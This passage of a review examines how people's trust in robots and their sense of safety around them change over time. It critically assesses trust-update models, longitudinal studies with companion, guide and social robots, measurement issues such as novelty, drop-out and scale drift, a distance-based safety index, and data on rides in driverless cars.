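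The model also predicted some people's trust poorly. Guo and Yang divided the participants into three types. "Bayesian decision makers" followed the three regularities, "oscillators" had trust that swung widely, and "disbelievers" reported very low trust throughout, whatever the drones did. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. These types are partly a product of the method, because one of the two measures used to sort people was the model's prediction error. Even so, a robot relying on this formula would misestimate some users' trust. For example, another hundred successes would raise the model's estimate of a disbeliever's trust but might not change the person's actual trust.

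Later versions of the Beta model relax the assumption that every task either succeeds or fails. Guo and colleagues allow performance to take any value between 0 and 1. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) describes a method that updates trust at every step within a task, using a performance measure learned from data rather than written by hand. A robot arm that swings too close to someone and then delivers a part safely could lower trust partway through the movement and raise it again at the end.

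### Adding risk, ambiguity and control

Alzahrani and colleagues, at Swansea University, argue that trust also depends on the risk in a situation, on people's dislike of uncertainty about when a robot will fail, and on whether they follow the robot or overrule it. Their model starts from the average of two questionnaires: one about how readily a person trusts other people, and one about the robot, which participants fill in once they know what it will do. Trust then moves a quarter of the way towards the person's latest experience:

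new trust = old trust + 0.25 × (experience − old trust)

Trust moves a quarter of the way toward the score of each experience, so trust of 0.60 rises to 0.65 after an experience that scores 0.80. This fraction is the same for good and bad experiences and doesn't shrink over time, so the rule includes continuity but neither negativity bias nor stabilisation. The order of events also matters. For example, someone starts at 0.60 and has three sessions that score 0.90 and one that scores 0.50. Their trust ends at 0.76 if the bad session comes first and at 0.71 if it comes last.

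The three added factors enter through the experience score, which starts at 1 and is reduced by two deductions. The first is based on comparing the person's decisions to overrule the robot with the risk and the outcome. For example, a successful override lowers the score when the risk is low but not when it is high. The second deduction, for ambiguity aversion, is the share of decisions in which the person followed bad advice or rejected good advice.

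Under these rules, the model's estimate of trust can rise even if the person never relies on the robot. If the robot gives wrong advice at every high-risk moment and the person rejects it every time, the experience scores a perfect 1, with no deductions, because every override succeeds, the risk is high and the overrides coincide exactly with the errors. The score seems to measure how well a person's overrides match the robot's errors more than it measures trust. The paper also describes risk inconsistently, in one place as the participant holding more cards than the opponent and in another as the opponent holding more.

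The cards come from the experiment that tested the model. Forty-five people played a bluffing game with NAO, a 58-centimetre humanoid robot that advised them whether to accept or challenge an opponent's claims. An experimenter in another room operated the robot from a script. Each person played four sessions of seven to eight minutes on one day and rated their trust after each. Average ratings rose from 0.80 to 0.85. The model's scores also rose, from 0.62 to 0.69, but stayed well below people's own ratings.

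In the paper's main result, people's ratings and the session number together explained 75% of the variation in the model's scores, compared with 15% for an earlier version. A robot would instead need to predict people's ratings from the model's scores. Those scores alone explained only 6.3% of the variation in ratings, or 10.4% when combined with the session number.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Alzahrani and colleagues report a correlation of 0.847 between the ratings and the scores, which would mean that each explains about 72% of the variation in the other. The spread of the numbers supports the lower figure. According to the main analysis, a difference of 0.10 between two people's ratings went with a difference of 0.09 between their scores, but the scores varied too little for that to be possible. On the evidence so far, we can learn little from the model about how much a particular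 person trusts the robot.

Alzahrani and colleagues also found that the model's learned trust correlated with people's general tendency to trust (0.563) and with their trust in the robot just before the game (0.536). They take this as support for Hoff and Bashir's layers of trust. But the model calculates learned trust starting from the average of those two measures, so some correlation was inevitable. The only risk to participants was losing a card game, so the study was also a weak test of a model whose main addition is risk.

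### A simulated team that trusts a bad robot

Researchers can also run an update rule on simulated people. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulates teams of five humans and five robots working through a stream of tasks for the equivalent of about 33 hours. The simulated humans lost more trust when tasks failed than they gained when tasks succeeded, and their trust also depended on how openly and how often the robots communicated. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times.

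| Scenario | Robot reliability | Tasks that succeeded | Starting trust (of 100) | Final trust | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 51% | 50 | 59 | +9 |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 64% | 20 | 38 | +18 |
| High workload | 70% | 51% | 50 | 61 | +11 |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 33% | 70 | 73 | +3 |
| Optimal | 82% | 57% | 50 | 63 | +13 |

The team with the unreliable robots succeeded in only 33% of its tasks but finished with the highest trust, 73. Kalluri concludes that continued work with an unreliable robot can inflate people's trust in it, but the team's high starting trust seems a simpler explanation. Kalluri set trust at 70 in that scenario and at 50 or 20 in the others, and the final order largely follows the starting order. Trust in the unreliable robots also rose less than trust in any other scenario. When Kalluri varied only reliability, trust rose with it (a correlation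 of 0.59).

It is still strange that trust in such poor robots rose at all. In a separate set of runs with 30% reliability, the simulated humans gained about twice as much trust as they lost, even though Kalluri had set each failure to count 1.5 times as much as a success. With seven tasks in ten failing, the losses should have been about 3.5 times the gains if only task outcomes affected trust. Most of the gains must have come from elsewhere in the program, and Kalluri points to mechanisms for forming and repairing trust that stayed active throughout. The Beta model has no such mechanisms. It would bring trust in a robot that succeeds 40% of the time down to 0.40 if successes and failures had equal weight, and to 0.18 if failures counted three times as much.

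Kalluri compared the simulation with a meta-analysis of human experiments by Hancock and colleagues. The simulation's correlations fell within the expected range for four of eight influences on trust, including reliability. But Kalluri had also used the meta-analysis to set the rates at which trust grows and falls, so this agreement is not independent evidence. No people took part in the simulation, so its finding that trust grows even in a robot that fails most of its tasks reflects only its assumptions unless people respond the same way.

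People might come closest to this when they cannot see the failures, as with the falls the hospital ward robot missed. All of these models require as input what the person noticed, which can differ from what the robot did. In the Beta model, a missed fall that nobody connects with the robot adds nothing to the count of failures, and a night that seems uneventful may add to the count of successes.

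## How trust develops over repeated sessions

Guo and Yang tested their formula for updating trust on about an hour of work with simulated drones, and Alzahrani and colleagues tested theirs on four short card games in one day. People who live or work with a robot also spend time away from it, when they may forget a failure or hear about one that someone else experienced. Researchers have to bring the same people back over days or weeks to measure how this time affects trust. Few have done so, and most of them studied small groups.

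### Three weeks with a companion robot

*Evaluating people's perceptions of trust in a robot*, by Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, describes a 2020 experiment in which six people visited a four-bedroom house twice a week for three weeks. A Care-O-bot 4 robot served drinks, made shopping lists, booked a restaurant and played games. It made the same two serious errors with every participant, on the first day for three of them and on the sixth and last day for the other three. It told a caller something private that the participant had shared with it, and an experimenter came in and announced that the robot had left the gas on. On all other days it worked perfectly.

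At the end of the last day, an alarm sounded and the robot reported a fire in the garage. It asked whether the robot, the participant, both of them together or the fire brigade should deal with it. Of the three participants who had just seen the errors, two left the fire to the robot and one chose to tackle it together with the robot. None of the three who had seen the errors on the first day involved the robot, even though it had worked without error for five sessions since.

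Rossi and colleagues conclude that early errors do more damage because people form their judgement of a robot at the start. This fits neither the Beta model, in which timing doesn't affect final trust, nor the time-series model, in which late errors do more damage. But six people are too few to settle the question. If timing made no difference and three of the six happened to be willing to involve the robot, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three were in the late-error group.

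The questionnaire ratings also conflict with people's choices about the fire. Those who left it to the robot after late errors rated the robot's reliability lower (4.17 out of 7) than those who called the fire brigade after early errors (6.17). The choice may have measured reliance more than trust. One participant who left the fire to the robot was frightened and rushed towards the exit, and someone who wants to get out may leave a robot behind without expecting it to deal with the fire.

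When the robot asked the six participants whether it had made any errors, two said no, one from each group. Rossi and colleagues suspect that these two did not want to criticise it directly. All six said they would trust it to remind them to take medicine, but not to look after people they loved or walk their pet. The experiment had six sessions but only one fire, so it shows how much participants trusted the robot after two different histories with it, but not how that trust developed.

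### Trust in competence and emotional trust

In *What's on your mind?*, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) measured trust three times and distinguished two kinds. Cognitive trust is the belief that a robot is competent and reliable. Affective trust is the belief that it cares about the person and is emotionally close to them. Someone who confides in a robot can expect a kind response, and be disappointed by a cold one, whether or not the robot can feel anything.

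Forty people, mostly students and recent graduates, talked with Navel, a robot with an expressive face. In each of three rounds, they described a personal concern, drew a card from an invented divination deck and discussed what it might mean. The robot showed emotion, used people's names and recalled earlier topics with half of them, and stayed neutral and impersonal with the other half. Each conversation lasted four to five minutes and the whole visit about 45, so the three rounds were minutes apart.

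Affective trust rose from 4.51 after the first round to 4.86 after the third, while cognitive trust did not change significantly. Ning and colleagues infer that people judge a robot's competence early and come to trust it emotionally more gradually. Participants' accounts partly support this. Thirteen said their trust in the robot's competence had stayed about the same, including one who had found the robot professional from the start, while seven said this trust had increased.

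The statistical evidence that the two kinds of trust changed differently is weak. Ning and colleagues report a p-value of 0.010 for the overall change in affective trust, but their test statistic corresponds to about 0.035. The p-value for cognitive trust is 0.093. Only the change in affective trust falls below the usual threshold of 0.05, but they did not report a test of whether the two changed by different amounts. They also did not measure trust before the first conversation, so they could not observe cognitive trust forming. Everyone drew the same cards in the same order, and the third card may simply have led to a better conversation than the first.

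The study found more clearly that people became surer of their own ratings between the first and second rounds, for both kinds of trust, after which their certainty levelled off. A person can therefore become more confident in a trust rating without changing it.

Theories of trust between people describe trust developing over much longer periods. Rhim and colleagues set out a three-stage version for robots. People first ask whether the robot will do as they expect, then draw on what they have learned about its abilities, and finally consider whether its values or interests match their own. Three conversations in one visit cannot show whether people go through these stages with a robot. *The persistence of first impressions* (2021) suggests that some early judgements last. According to Rossi and colleagues' summary, people initially found one robot design less appealing than the others and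 continued to do so over repeated interactions, although their unease about the robots rose and fell.

### Weeks of use in museums, workplaces and care

The museum study of a guide robot by Hata and colleagues shows how much individuals can differ over three weeks. All six blind participants attended all three weekly sessions. When people or objects blocked the way, participants could speak up themselves or press a button to make the robot speak. The table shows how often they left the speaking to the robot.

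| Participant | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0% | 57% | 13% |
| P2 | 83% | 88% | 93% |
| P3 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| P4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| P6 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| Average | 48% | 77% | 77% |

On average, delegation rose after the first week and then stayed level. Only P3 and P5 followed this pattern, with P3 rising by 14 percentage points and P5 by 80. P1 tried the robot's voice in the second week and then mostly stopped using it, while P4 used it every time from the start.

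These percentages measure reliance, and the reasons participants gave for relying on the robot had little to do with growing trust. P4 said she was not good at calling out to strangers, and P2 and P3 found that the robot's voice carried better in a noisy room. The second session also took place on a different floor from the other two, with different obstacles, which could explain some of the rise and fall in P1's reliance.

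In *Familiarity Breeds Affinity* (2025), an organisation that runs three university canteens placed the humanoid robot Pepper in one of them for six weeks. Afterwards, employees ranked pictures of ten social robots, including Pepper, by overall impression, how human-like they seemed and how acceptable they would be at work. The study compared staff who had interacted with Pepper with staff who had not, and concluded that familiarity made people like the robot more. It measured attitudes rather than trust, and only after the six weeks, so it cannot show when attitudes changed. If employees could choose whether to approach Pepper, those who already liked robots may have been more likely to do so.

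*Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026) followed one runner through five sessions with a robot that set his pace, for a total of 11 kilometres. His ratings of trust, ease and helpfulness stayed about level, while his rating of fun dropped slightly after the first session.

There is still little evidence on trust from care settings, although the need for it is well recognised. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues that robots in care homes need evaluation over long periods because trust changes and has to be maintained. The hospital ward robot study lasted for weeks, but it tracked staff's understanding rather than their trust.

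*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk et al., 2026) describes a planned study that will also measure trust. Nurses, therapists, relatives and others who look after older adults will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms in a realistic home. One group will make three visits, the first for training, and the other will make only the last two. The researchers will compare how well participants think the robot performs with how well it actually performs, which should help show whether any rise in trust is justified.

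### The novelty effect

*Feeding the Coffee Habit* (2023), a long-term study of a robot barista, describes the novelty effect as an initial excitement that fades. If this excitement raises people's first trust ratings, later ratings will fall even if people expect the robot to perform just as well as before. Fading excitement can also hide a real gain in trust. If a month of good service adds half a point to someone's trust rating while the loss of novelty takes half a point off, the rating will stay the same.

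People's behaviour towards a robot can change for the same reason. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people to stand up and move during breaks. Fewer people stood up immediately in the second session than in the first, and fewer stayed active for the whole break. The paper suggests that participants were at first curious about what the robot would do, and lost interest when they realised that it did not respond to their actions. It also suggests that they had complied out of politeness, which wore off as the robot became familiar. In either case, a researcher who measured trust by compliance would have recorded a loss of trust.

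Novelty probably affects some measures more than others. The runner's fun declined while his trust did not, though one person's ratings are weak evidence. *How does children’s anthropomorphism of a social robot develop over time?* surveyed 8- and 9-year-olds six times and found that they saw the robot as most human-like after their first interaction with it, so a study that ended there would have recorded only the highest ratings.

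Researchers can introduce the robot to different groups on different dates to distinguish the effect of fading novelty from the effect of events that affect all groups at once. If trust ratings always dip in a group's second week with the robot, whatever the date, fading novelty is the likely cause. If every group's ratings dip in the same calendar week, something probably happened to the robot or the workplace.

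### Who leaves, and what the average hides

Average trust can also rise because people who distrust the robot stop taking part. Suppose ten workers rate their trust in a robot arm at 6 out of 7 and another ten rate it at 3, for an average of 4.5. If half of the second group leaves the study and everyone else gives the same rating in the next survey, the average will rise to 5.0.

Drop-out distorts the curve in this way only if it is related to trust. Staff on the hospital ward, for example, missed questionnaires mainly because of shifts and holidays. Such gaps make an average less precise but don't necessarily push it up or down. Researchers can check whether drop-out is related to trust by comparing the last ratings of people who left with everyone else's ratings from the same round. Analysing only those who completed every round avoids comparing different groups from one round to the next,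 but the result describes only people willing to stay.

Someone can also give up on one of a robot's functions while remaining in the study. In the museum, P5 twice asked the robot to describe the surroundings in the first week and never asked again, although he let it do all the talking to strangers in the second and third weeks. His overall trust rating could easily have failed to reflect that change.

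Changes in a person's trust are even harder to track in public places. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most field studies look at isolated encounters or combine data from different users, and few examine how the same person behaves on each return visit. Few of the people who disliked a café robot in its first month are probably still customers in its third.

Even with complete data, average trust can stay flat while trust rises in some groups and falls in others. Müller, Nohe and colleagues (2025) tested this with office software, on a larger scale than the robot studies have. In *Building trust in workplace information systems*, they surveyed 157 employees of four companies four times as their employers introduced new systems. Trust steadily rose in some companies, stayed level in others and steadily fell elsewhere. Employees in companies where trust rose had a better opinion of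 the system and of the support they received, but only the qualities of the system were linked to trust at every time point.

### What a rating of 5 means after two months

People can use a rating scale differently as they gain experience. On the first day, the worker at the bench may expect nine parts in ten to arrive, and rate their trust in the robot arm at 5 out of 7 because that seems good for a robot. Two months later, after seeing a similar arm on the next line deliver 49 parts in 50, they still expect nine in ten from their own arm but now rate it 3. If their own arm had improved, they might have kept rating it 5 while expecting more of it.

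A statistical check called a test of measurement invariance can detect some of these shifts. It treats each answer in a questionnaire as a combination of the person's trust and features of the question:

answer to a question = b + k × trust + random variation

Here b is how high people tend to score that question regardless of how much they trust the robot, and k is how closely their answers follow their trust. Researchers estimate both for every question at each time point and test whether the same values fit throughout. For example, if a question is about whether the robot feels familiar, people will agree more after two months even if they trust it no more than before. The b for that question has risen, which raises the average score and makes it look as if trust has grown.

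The test needs several questions and many participants, so a study with six people cannot use it. It also cannot distinguish a fall in trust from a case where experience makes people stricter on every question in proportion to that question's k, because the answers would be the same.

Neither Rossi and colleagues nor Ning and colleagues report such a test. Rossi and colleagues did check how consistently participants answered related questions about their attitudes to robots, but consistent answers on one day do not show that the questions will mean the same to participants on another. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022) compared two established trust questionnaires with a single question and found that all three detected clear breaks in trust equally well. One question may therefore be enough to detect a sharp drop in trust after a failure, but this does not show that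 it can reliably measure a slow change over months, when people have time to change what they mean by a given rating.

Some study designs reduce the problem. Hata and colleagues reminded participants of their earlier answers and asked whether their views had changed. This gives people a fixed point of comparison but may also encourage them to repeat their earlier answers. A ranking, like the one in the canteen study, does not depend on how participants interpret a 5, though Pepper could move up because another robot had moved down. Researchers could also ask participants to forecast how many of the next 50 parts the arm will drop, since a number of parts means the same thing in every session and can be compared with what happens.

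### When people choose to report their trust

In most studies, participants rate their trust at moments the researchers choose. The 65 students in *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task* (Dekarske, Bales and colleagues, 2024) could move a trust slider whenever they liked. In each of ten trials, they directed a simulated robot arm to place four coloured cubes on a rack in a space station. An algorithm called Gamma controlled the arm in some trials and placed every cube correctly, while an algorithm called Echo controlled it in the others and misplaced half the cubes. The students could see which algorithm was running.

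Participants moved the slider during only 556 of the 2,061 grasps (27%). When they did, their trust ratings followed the robot's reliability, rising by an average of 16 points out of 100 with Gamma and falling by 15 with Echo. In 85% of responses to a survey afterwards, participants gave accuracy or the placement of the cubes as a reason for changing their trust.

Dekarske and colleagues then modelled when during a grasp people moved the slider to give a rating. Their model estimates how likely someone who has not yet moved it is to do so in the next moment. In the first three grasps of a trial, this likelihood was about seven times as high after the arm had put the cube down as before, and in the last grasp it was about ten times as high. The timing depended little on whether the cube was in the right place or on the person's level of trust. People apparently waited for the outcome before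 rating it, whether it was good or bad.

Performance may still have had a sizable effect on trust. The model covers only grasps that someone rated, so it also cannot show whether failures made people more likely to give a rating. Failures may have made ratings slightly more likely, since the researchers assigned the algorithms at random and people gave 303 ratings with Echo and 253 with Gamma.

Voluntary trust ratings cluster at the ends of tasks. Most of the students' ratings came during the last grasp of a trial, when no further cube was waiting. A long stretch without a rating may mean that trust was steady or that the person was too busy to report a change.

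### What a single session can show

Rhim and colleagues criticise the many single-session studies for mainly capturing the first stage of trust, in which people ask whether the robot will do as they expect. *Feeding the Coffee Habit* similarly argues that short studies do not generalise well to everyday life. Short studies remain common largely because long ones take much more effort and participants are hard to recruit.

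A single session can still show what causes short-term changes in trust. Dekarske and colleagues chose the algorithm at random for each trial, so they can attribute the opposite movements of the slider to the robot's reliability. Ning and colleagues varied the robot's manner between two groups. Affective trust was 5.07 with the warm robot and 4.36 with the neutral one, a difference twice as large as the rise over three rounds.

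A single session can't show whether such an effect lasts. The warm robot's advantage may have come partly from novelty, or it may have grown as people got to know the robot. Inviting both groups back a month later, with the same two versions of the robot, would help distinguish these possibilities, as long as the people who disliked the robot also returned.

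## How perceived safety changes with exposure

A person's trust in a robot can stay level over several sessions while their sense of safety near it rises or falls. For example, a worker may expect a robot arm to deliver nine parts in ten both on the first day and two months later, but lean back from it only on the first day. Some studies have found that people feel safer the more time they spend around a robot. In others, people with more experience of a robot apparently felt slightly less safe with it. The results differ partly because of what happened during the exposure and partly because of how the researchers measured perceived safety.

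### What makes a robot feel safe or unsafe

A robot that is close or fast can feel unsafe because it leaves a person less time to react. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot can also feel unsafe because its user cannot predict how it will respond to a command. The paper distinguishes legible motion, which lets an onlooker work out early what the robot is trying to do, from predictable motion, which matches what the onlooker expects once they know its aim. Predictability therefore depends on the person as well as the robot. If a robot arm always swings wide on the left before it reaches a tray, the swing may startle a newcomer, while someone who works with the arm every day may no longer notice it.

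Akalin, Kristoffersson and Loutfi (2022) give a longer list of factors in *Do you feel safe with your robot?*: comfort, experience or familiarity, predictability, sense of control, transparency and trust. To test some of these, they had 27 young adults play a quiz with Pepper, a humanoid robot 1.2 metres tall. The first round was ordinary, but in each of the four later rounds the robot misbehaved in a different way. In one, it announced an error, went to sleep for 30 seconds, then moved towards the participant with an alarming sound and opened and closed its hands. In another, it came just as close, showed arithmetic problems and demanded an answer every 1.5 seconds. Participants filled in questionnaires after each round, and the table shows their average scores.

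| What the robot did | Perceived safety (1 to 5) | Sense of control (1 to 8) | Trust (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran an ordinary quiz | 3.70 | 5.30 | 86 |
| Criticised every answer | 3.34 | 4.25 | 70 |
| Behaved unpredictably | 3.54 | 5.10 | 74 |
| Came close and demanded answers | 2.97 | 2.82 | 68 |
| Stopped responding and marked right answers wrong | 2.90 | 3.98 | 43 |

Participants felt significantly less safe than in the ordinary round only when the robot demanded answers or malfunctioned. They gave the malfunction the lowest safety score, although it put nobody in physical danger.

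Participants felt significantly safer when the robot approached and behaved unpredictably than when it approached and demanded answers. It stopped about 0.6 metres away in both rounds, so distance does not explain the difference. The experimenters had asked participants to stay seated, and one said she felt trapped because she could not move away. The arithmetic may also have added stress.

Unpredictable behaviour had surprisingly little effect. Akalin and colleagues suggest that participants tolerated it because it was brief and did not disturb the quiz. Several participants also said they felt comfortable knowing that the experimenter could come in if anything went wrong. Someone alone at home with a robot would not have that reassurance.

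When a participant's comfort, sense of control or trust changed from round to round, their perceived safety tended to change with it (correlations of 0.78, 0.72 and 0.67). Some of this agreement was built into the questionnaire, because the items on perceived safety covered how comfortable and in control people felt and how reliable the robot seemed.

Akalin and colleagues include experience as a factor on the basis of earlier research, as their experiment did not vary how much experience people had with the robot. They found that participants' average heart rate was highest at the start and fell over the session, which lasted 45 minutes to an hour, and they suggest that the novelty was wearing off. But heart rate can also fall because people have been sitting down for a while. Participants' safety ratings were highest in the first round, so they seem to have calmed down physically even as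 the robot gave them reasons to feel less safe.

Signals from the body could be useful in long studies, where frequent questionnaires would become tedious. A computer model using skin conductance and heartbeat correctly classified moments as high or low in perceived safety 79% of the time, compared with at most 57% using facial expressions. However, only 16 people's signals were good enough to use, and the model may have learned from other moments in the same rounds it was tested on, so it could do much worse with a new person.

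### A safety index with a personal parameter

*Integrating Perceptions* combines distance, speed and individual differences in a single index, which runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe):

index = ((d − s − D_min) ÷ (D_max − D_min))^ρ

- d is the distance between the person and the robot.
- D_min is 0.46 metres and D_max is 3.7 metres. These come from research on personal space, where they mark the edge of intimate space and the start of public space.
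- s is the distance the robot needs to stop, which is the square of the relative speed divided by twice the robot's maximum deceleration. It counts as negative when the robot and the person are moving apart.
- ρ is the personal parameter.

If a robot stands still 1.5 metres away, the part in brackets is 1.04 ÷ 3.24, or 0.32. The index is also 0.32 for a person whose parameter is 1, but for a person whose parameter is 0.29, it is 0.32 to the power of 0.29, or about 0.72. Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power below 1 makes it larger, so a low parameter describes someone who feels safe with a robot nearby.

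The next table adds movement at 0.75 metres per second. The robot can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 0.28 metres to stop.

| Robot 1.5 metres away | ρ = 0.29 | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Standing still | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Approaching | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.05 |

In this example, the personal parameter affects the score much more than the robot's movement does. The formula has no separate terms for predictability, control or trust, so the parameter must account for all of them. If the worker at the bench got used to the arm, their parameter would fall, and the same pass would score higher.

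For everyone, the index is 0 when a stationary robot is 0.46 metres away or less and 1 when it is 3.7 metres away or more. It therefore cannot represent someone who feels safe while a robot is touching them, or someone who feels uneasy with a robot across a large room.

### Did a second ride feel less safe?

The researchers tested the index in a mock medical evacuation at the University of Georgia with 61 people, whose average age was 20. A wheeled robot drove along an 11-metre route to collect a casualty and take them to an ambulance. Thirty-one participants played casualties and rode on the robot, while the other 30 stood beside its route. The robot drove itself slowly, drove itself fast or moved under remote control, and each person had two trials in each mode, in random order. After every trial, they rated how safe they had felt at different stages.

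The researchers then estimated each person's parameter from the measured distances and speeds and that person's ratings of one stage. For the passengers, this stage was the robot's approach before it picked them up. The passengers' average parameter was 0.29, compared with 0.97 for the bystanders.

The passengers rated their safety lower, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.29, so their low parameter does not mean that they felt safer. The parameter describes how safe someone feels given how close the robot is. Because the robot drove right up to the passengers, even a middling rating produced a low parameter.

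According to the paper, repeated exposure made the passengers feel less safe. The table shows the index and the ratings from the first and second trials.

| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers' fitted index (0 to 1) | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Passengers' own ratings (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 4.11 |
| Bystanders' fitted index (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Bystanders' own ratings (1 to 5) | 4.29 | 4.30 |

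The conclusion rests on the fall in the passengers' index, which was statistically significant. But their own ratings of the approach rose.

The disagreement could come from how the researchers fitted the index. They estimated one parameter per person from all three modes, so it presumably had the same value in both trials. If so, the index could fall only because the robot was closer or approaching faster. For a passenger with a parameter of 0.29, and ignoring speed, an index of 0.88 corresponds to about 2.5 metres and 0.83 to about 2.2 metres. The fall is therefore evidence of a small change in the measured distances or speeds. It cannot show that passengers felt less safe at a given distance, because that was fixed in the calculation.

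The ratings are better evidence of how the passengers felt. They rose by 0.53 points, about half a standard deviation, which is probably too much to be chance among 31 people. The bystanders' ratings hardly changed, so people probably did not all rate more generously as the session went on. However, the paper lists the same effect size for the passengers' ratings as for their index, so it is unclear whether the researchers tested the ratings separately.

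The ratings can be evidence only of a short-term gain in perceived safety during the approach, because all six trials took place one after another. Their order was random, so a passenger's first trial in one mode could have been their fifth ride. Neither the index nor these ratings measure how people felt once they were on the robot.

If both changes are real, the passengers felt safer even though the robot was slightly closer or faster. A parameter estimated from the second trials alone would then probably be lower than one estimated from the first. The researchers had predicted this, so their data may support the hypothesis they reported as unconfirmed.

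### People who had met the robot before

*Safe Spot* (Hashimoto, Hagens and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that experience might lower perceived safety. In the study, 21 people each walked past Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, 32 times, either head-on in a corridor or where two paths crossed. The robot trotted with its legs extended and its arm raised in half the trials, and crawled with its legs bent in the other half. Participants felt safer when it crawled (3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when it trotted).

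Eleven of the participants had seen Spot in person before the study, and the other ten had seen it only in photos or videos. The researchers expected the first group to feel safer, but it gave slightly lower safety ratings (3.3 compared with 3.5, p = 0.03). Both groups kept about the same distance from Spot in the corridor, took about the same time to get past it, and were about equally likely to go first where the paths crossed.

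Participants' comments suggest how experience could have this effect. One said they felt "less comfortable" near the robot after it seemed to stumble. Another noticed that it sometimes stopped and sometimes kept walking, and thought this inconsistency could scare people. But three participants said their impression of Spot improved over the trials. These comments are about the experiment, so they do not show what the eleven had seen Spot do before it.

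The difference between the groups is also weak evidence. It is only 0.2 points, whereas Pepper's malfunction lowered perceived safety by 0.8 on a similar questionnaire. Each person rated the robot in four combinations of posture and setting, and the p-value seems to have been calculated as if these ratings were independent, which overstates how much information 21 people provide. The study didn't assign people to meet Spot beforehand, so those who had may have differed in other ways, such as knowing more about how robots fail. The other ten had also met Spot many times by the time they filled in the questionnaire.

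The lack of a difference in behaviour is also hard to interpret. The researchers had told everyone not to collide with the robot, and the corridor was only 1.2 metres wide, so someone who felt uneasy had little room to keep further away.

### How close people let a robot come after five weeks

Changes in approach distance are easier to interpret when researchers follow the same people over time. *Living with Robots* (Koay, Syrdal and colleagues, 2007) followed 12 people through eight sessions of about an hour each with a robot in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. In weeks 1, 2 and 5, the robot drove towards them and they pressed a button when it was as close as they wanted. Between these tests, they played a game with it, watched television while it interrupted to serve them, and decided whether to open a door for it.

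The average preferred distance was 565 millimetres in week 1, 570 in week 2 and 514 in week 5. People let the robot come about 5 centimetres closer after a month, although the change was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.066).

In Miller and colleagues' experiment, people let a humanoid robot drive 16 centimetres closer to them on its second approach than on its first. This may not conflict with Koay and colleagues' result, because each of their averages covers twelve approaches. If people relaxed after the first one or two, the change would barely show in the week 1 average.

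Habituation may also have changed which kinds of approach people preferred. In week 1, 33 people, including the 12 who continued, let the robot come closer from the side than from the front, and let mechanical-looking robots come closer than humanoid ones. Among the 12, these differences were not significant in the later weeks, which Koay and colleagues attribute to habituation. But a difference is harder to detect among 12 people than among 33. Over the whole study, robot appearance had at least as large an effect on the 12 as on all 33 in week 1.

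People who let a robot come closer don't necessarily feel more comfortable. Participants accepted the shortest distances when they had to examine cups on a tray the robot carried, but most did not choose this as the most comfortable kind of interaction. They apparently let the robot come close because the task required it, just as the worker at the bench must let a robot come close to take a part.

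The researchers also found signs that people wanted more control as they got used to the robot. In some approaches, the button stopped the robot or made it turn away. In others, it only recorded the distance, and the robot kept coming until it was 12 centimetres away. In week 5, five participants found the task with the cups the most comfortable interaction when the button controlled the robot, but only one did when it didn't. These numbers are very small, and control over the robot made no significant difference to preferred distance. Koay and colleagues suggest that people may need to feel able to step in, even if they rarely do.

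Five weeks may also be too short to see where people's attitudes settle. *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes* reports on 70 robots placed in people's homes for up to six months. Users' evaluations fell at first but rose again with longer use. The paper attributes the rise to the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like something as it becomes familiar. These evaluations were not specifically about safety, and the average could also have risen because dissatisfied users dropped out.

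### When exposure reassures and when it alarms

Exposure seems to reassure people when the robot behaves consistently, they can stop it or move away, and it proves less threatening than they expected. Exposure is more likely to alarm them when they see the robot stumble or act inconsistently, or when it comes close and they cannot get away. The evidence on control is the strongest because Akalin and colleagues deliberately changed the robot's behaviour. The evidence on earlier experience comes mainly from comparisons between people who may have differed in other ways.

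People's prior expectations could explain why the same exposure makes some feel safer and others less safe. Suppose a robot arm brushes against a worker's sleeve on one pass in a hundred. A nervous newcomer who expects this on one pass in ten will feel safer with experience, while a newcomer who has seen only the manufacturer's video and expects it on one pass in a thousand will feel less safe. If both keep count of the passes with and without contact, as in the Beta model of trust, their estimates will move towards one in a hundred from opposite directions. A study that averaged their safety ratings might find no change.

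A ride in a driverless car can reassure people even though it provides little evidence about physical safety. Bishop (2026) reports in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* that 40% of US adults who had ridden in one would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5% of those who had not. Some of this gap probably existed before the ride, because people who already trust the technology are more likely to try it. In an earlier survey covered in Autobody News' *Most People Not Embracing Robotaxis in Their Community*, 47% of riders gained trust during a ride, while 51% already had high trust and kept it. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). An independent study covered in TechSpot's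 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes of any kind per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. At either rate, more than 99.99% of five-mile trips end without a crash, so one smooth ride is almost no evidence about which driver is safer. A passenger may also never encounter the situations that cause the most trouble. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents in construction zones.

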